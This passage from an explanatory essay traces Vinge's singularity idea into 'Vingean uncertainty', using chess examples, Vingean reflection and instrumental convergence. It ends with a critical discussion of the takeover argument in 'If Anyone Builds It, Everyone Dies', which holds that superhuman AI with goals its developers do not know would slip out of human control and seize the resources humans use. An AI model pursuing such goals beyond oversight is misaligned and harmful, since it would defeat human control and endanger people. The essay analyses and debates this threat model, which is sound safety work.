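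The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a more practical objection. If we could know nothing about the world after the singularity, we would have no reason to try to make it go well, because we couldn't tell what our actions would lead to. He thought we could predict quite a lot, for example that superhuman minds would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that their values would depend on what their makers gave them. Those forecasts may be wrong, but Vinge had already accepted the underlying point. In 1993 he compared the singularity to an avalanche and said we have the freedom to set its initial conditions, though it might not be clear which nudge was right. In 1998 he told Hanson that if the change came slowly, speculating about superhumans would be "a matter of life and death", which would make no sense if they were completely unknowable. Eliezer Yudkowsky,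 an AI theorist who also took part in the exchange, later rejected total unknowability too.

In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch goes further than Hanson. He argues that humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. Other minds might be faster or have more memory, but we could make up the difference with computers. On this view, people have crossed a threshold that dogs have not, and there isn't another one above us. Vinge's example of the sped-up dog therefore applies only to creatures below the threshold.

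If Deutsch is right, strong superhumanity doesn't exist. Nobody has shown that he is, and a mind below some further threshold might have no way of noticing it. But even if he is right, much of Vinge's point still holds, because being able to understand something eventually doesn't help a forecaster much when there is a deadline. If someone spent a year working through half a minute of the fast prisoner's thoughts, the prisoner would have had another million years to think by the end of it.

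Vinge often told of another objection, which he first heard at the 1982 conference. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he attributes it to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who agreed with everything except the word "singularity". Moravec said that people who took part in the change would find it smooth and intelligible, and added, "I intend to ride that curve". Vinge conceded that unintelligibility might be moot if we become smarter ourselves as we go. The objection is especially awkward for Vinge because he began with intelligence amplification, in which the superhuman mind starts out as one of us.

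The objection works only if people can keep up. Vinge thought the transition might conceivably take about a hundred hours, although most of his friends found this very unlikely, and few people could join it in that time. The objection also depends on who would be doing the understanding. Vinge told Lightspeed that he surely understood the zygote he grew from as well as it ever understood itself, but that it didn't understand him very well. Similarly, Moravec's successor might look back on the whole curve and find it clear, but that would not have helped Moravec predict it in 1982.

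## Vingean uncertainty: foreseeing the result but not the moves

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, recalled borrowing *True Names and Other Dangers* from a library and coming across Vinge's idea in the second paragraph of page 47, in a sentence about "a kind of singularity." He first thought that Vinge was right, and then thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

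Page 47 is part of Vinge's note to "Bookworm, Run!", so Yudkowsky probably read about Campbell's letter at the same sitting. But he singled out the sentence about the singularity and didn't mention Campbell. Years later, he wrote the page *Vingean uncertainty* for Arbital, a reference site for mathematics and AI safety. It opens with a long quotation from the note that runs from Campbell's rejection to the singularity.

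The technical paper *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives a different source. It says that Yudkowsky and his co-author Marcello Herreshoff named the "Vingean principle" in 2013 after Vinge's 1993 essay. This account does not mention Campbell.

### Why you can't predict a better chess player

Yudkowsky restated the limit on writers as Vinge's Law, the rule that characters can't be significantly smarter than their authors. In Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, he gives the nonfiction version, Vinge's Principle, which is that you can't predict exactly what an agent will do in a domain where it is smarter than you. General Pederson says nearly the same thing at Norman's bedside.

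Yudkowsky's usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose you could predict the move Deep Blue would make in any position.
2. Then in your own games you could work out what Deep Blue would do in your place, and do it.
3. You would therefore play as well as Deep Blue.
4. You don't play that well, so you can't predict all of its moves.

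The words "in any position" matter, because someone who has memorized one of Deep Blue's games can predict every move of a replay and still be a poor player. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) makes a stronger claim, that anyone who could predict a top chess program could beat it. That is also plausible, since a player who knew all the program's replies could look for a line in which it makes a mistake.

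The argument is sound, but it proves only that you will miss some of the moves, not how many. When the rules leave a grandmaster only one legal move, a beginner can predict it. Someone who could predict 95% of Deep Blue's moves, with the misses scattered at random, would get all forty moves of a typical game right about one time in eight. Even so, the forecaster might be a much weaker player, because the two moves missed in an average game could be the ones that decide it.

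Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, extends the argument from chess to decisions in general. He argues that anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. He accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance, and says only that nobody can predict the particular actions "precisely and consistently". He also suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. This looks doubtful for large gaps. In the 2008 blog post *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky says he plays chess too badly to tell Kasparov from an ordinary grandmaster. He would guess the same move for both in any position, so he would expect about as many surprises from each.

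The principle also fails where people already know the best play. Most adults know how to avoid losing at tic-tac-toe, so a superhuman mind cannot surprise them with a better strategy, although it may choose among several equally good squares. In Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, Yudkowsky limits the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. Some forecasting tasks are similar. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical AI that predicts the next picture from a webcam pointed at the sky. Greater skill makes this AI's answers easier to guess, because any good system will predict blue, grey or the dark of night, and never plaid.

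A reader commenting under Yudkowsky's page on the principle raised another difficulty, asking whether a person could predict Deep Blue's move by working through its calculations on paper. This is possible in theory, but Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second, and someone who checked one position a second without sleeping would need more than six years to cover one second of its search. Yudkowsky's version of the principle applies to people "without machine aid". With a second computer, you could run a copy of Deep Blue and read off its move, but then the copy would be making the prediction. Running a copy works well for chess, where the copy needs only the position. To predict an agent at large in the world, you would have to give the copy everything the original will see, including events that haven't happened yet.

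A stronger player isn't stronger in every position. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position in which White has extra pieces that can't accomplish anything. A human can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, evaluates it as clearly winning for White until its search gets close enough to the rule that ends a game after fifty moves without progress. A system can also be hard to predict without being smart. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes an AI that is less competent than a human overall but searches among options that humans have trouble with. So a surprising move doesn't show that the player is better than you.

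### Confidence in the result

Vingean uncertainty means being less sure of a smarter agent's particular actions but more sure of their final result. As Deep Blue gets better at chess, its programmers become less able to predict its next move but more confident that it will win.

This clearly departs from Vinge's claim that the future beyond the singularity is unknowable. Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that Vingean uncertainty does not mean that we "can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves". Earlier, in *Re: What is the singularity?*, Yudkowsky (2001) reposted a letter he had published the year before in the programming magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*. In that letter, the singularity still meant that minds smarter than ours would appear and our forecasts would stop working. By October 2008, he was writing about a "weird balance" between unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes,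 in a post later recirculated in *seq rerun expected creative surprises*.

His best illustration involves only ordinary people. In *Belief in Intelligence*, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at any junction, but he is confident they will reach the airport, and would be just as confident if they had set out from a different house. He only needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight and can find the way.

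A reader replied that there is nothing strange about this, because every control system works the same way. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. This is a fair point, and it shows that Vingean uncertainty doesn't depend on anything mysterious about intelligence. But you can't predict when the heating will come on because you don't know tomorrow's weather, whereas in chess you can see the whole board and know all the rules and still can't predict Deep Blue's moves.

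Confidence in the result is also limited, since even the best player can't win a chess game with only a king. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that in chaotic systems, atomic-scale uncertainties can grow enough to make large-scale motion unpredictable, however intelligent the forecaster. If an agent's plan relied on such a forecast, its intelligence would not guarantee success.

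### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Yudkowsky explains the chess case by inventing a second player, RandomBlue. On every turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each possible move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to your probabilities. You therefore have the same expectations about both players' next moves, but not about who will win.

Suppose a game has ten critical turns. On each, four moves look equally good to you, but only one saves the game, so you give each move a 25% chance of being played. RandomBlue has a one-in-four chance of finding the saving move each time, so it survives all ten turns with probability 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. A player who can see which move is right survives every time, and one who errs on 1% of the critical turns still survives about 90% of such games. You should expect the skilled player to survive and RandomBlue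 to lose, even though you assign the same probabilities to their individual moves.

Multiplying ten chances of 25% gives the right answer for RandomBlue but not for Deep Blue, because you are unsure of two things on each turn: which move saves the game and which move the player will choose. With RandomBlue, these are unrelated, so each of the sixteen combinations of saving move and chosen move has a probability of 6.25%, and the player survives in only four of them. Deep Blue will play whichever move saves the game, so the four combinations in which it survives have a probability of 25% each and the other twelve have none. If you look only at the chosen move, each option has a probability of 25% for both players. Your knowledge that Deep Blue is good at chess is in the link between the two uncertainties, which a list of probabilities for its moves leaves out.

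The example works only if the forecaster can't compute every consequence of what they know. You know the rules and the position, and together they determine which move saves the game. If you could work out all the consequences, you would know the saving move and give it a probability close to 100%. RandomBlue, drawing from that forecast, would then almost always play it too, and the difference between the players would disappear. Standard probability theory assumes that reasoners can work out all the consequences of what they know, which is called logical omniscience. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing an elaborate machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A real person might know exactly how the machine is built and still not know where the ball will come out. Chess has no hidden facts, but in games with hidden cards, or on the drive to the airport, ordinary ignorance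 of the facts can produce the same effect.

Surprising moves by the two players also call for opposite reactions. Say you gave a queen sacrifice a 2% chance. If RandomBlue plays it, the random draw has probably produced a bad move, and you can expect to win sooner. If Deep Blue plays it, the program must have rated the sacrifice above every alternative, including the move you thought was best, so you can conclude that you missed something and are in more trouble than you thought.

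### Trusting a smarter successor

An AI that designs a more intelligent successor also has to deal with Vingean uncertainty. Fallenstein and Soares, then researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, call the reasoning it needs "Vingean reflection" in MIRI's *New report* (2015). The AI can't check everything its successor would do, because if it could, the successor would be no smarter. It has to judge the design more abstractly, much as Deep Blue's programmers studied how the program searched for moves and concluded that it would play to win. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the usual model of a rational agent, which maximizes expected utility, doesn't capture this, so they turned to agents that rely on formal proofs. Ideally, such an agent would reason that its own methods are sound and its successor uses similar ones, so the successor's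 must be sound too. But Gödel showed that a sufficiently powerful, consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency, and agents that simply trust themselves in this way end up in contradictions. Researchers have found only partial solutions, in toy models. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes a related safeguard that would require programs that modify themselves to supply a proof with each change.

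### What if nobody knows the goal?

The main objection to Vingean uncertainty is that you can foresee the result only if you know what the agent is trying to achieve. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), writing that he could predict the outcome of Kasparov's game "because I know, and understand, Kasparov's goals". The rules of chess define winning, and Deep Blue's programmers built that definition into the machine. But developers mostly shape modern AI systems by training, and may not know what goals the training has produced. Yampolskiy notes that we may know even the overall goal only in vague terms, such as making the world better.

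Knowing that an agent is skilled helps you predict the outcome much less if you don't know its goal. If a very strong chess player is equally likely to be trying to win or trying to lose, you can be confident that the player will succeed, but you should still give even odds on who wins. Similarly, predicting that a superhuman mind will get what it wants rules out hardly anything if you don't know what it wants, because almost any outcome is one that some possible mind would want.

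Yudkowsky replies with instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will find many of the same means useful. On Arbital he imagines finding a giant alien machine. We might recognize its superconducting cables as an efficient way to move electrical power, even if we had no idea what the power was for. So we may be surer of a smart agent's strategies than of its goals. Soares and Fallenstein apply this to AI, arguing that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so by default a superintelligent agent would have a reason to take the ones humans are using.

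This reply recovers only part of the lost forecast. In the alien example, somebody has already built the machine and we can inspect it, whereas a forecaster has to describe it in advance. Known physics helps a little. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that the physics of energy production is so well understood that whatever a superintelligence built would probably be something humans had at least considered. But "nearly any goal" refers to all possible goals, so we can infer little from it about which ones training tends to produce. An agent that wanted only to finish a small task and then stop would have little use for a power station, so Yampolskiy overstates the case when he calls instrumental goals "universal".

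Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this kind of forecast in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their thesis is that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it, which AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes as the "one easy call" in a future that is otherwise hard to imagine. According to a critical review in Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares say that Stockfish "wants" to win at chess, in the sense that it defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning. They argue that training any mind to succeed also trains it to want things. They expect companies to have trouble controlling what a superintelligence wants, and compare this with humans' craving for ice cream and Doritos. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about us at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to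 die as a side effect".

Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore predicting a result while knowing neither the moves nor the goal. Chess is good evidence for their claim that a much stronger player usually gets the result it wants. It can't show that AI systems will have far-reaching goals, or that those goals will leave no room for people, because these claims depend on how training works.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book isn't full of evidence, as its title would lead a reader to expect. They have a stake in this, since they write for Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and they say their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. Still, the complaint has some force by Yudkowsky's own standard. In 2008 he wrote that calling Kasparov the better player means making a falsifiable prediction about how the game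 will end. Kasparov had played hundreds of serious games by then, so anybody could check how such predictions had turned out. Nobody has a comparable record for superhuman AI, and if the book is right, humans won't survive to compile one. Its forecast may still be true, but confidence in it has to come from evidence about the goals that AI systems acquire in training, which researchers can look for in existing systems.
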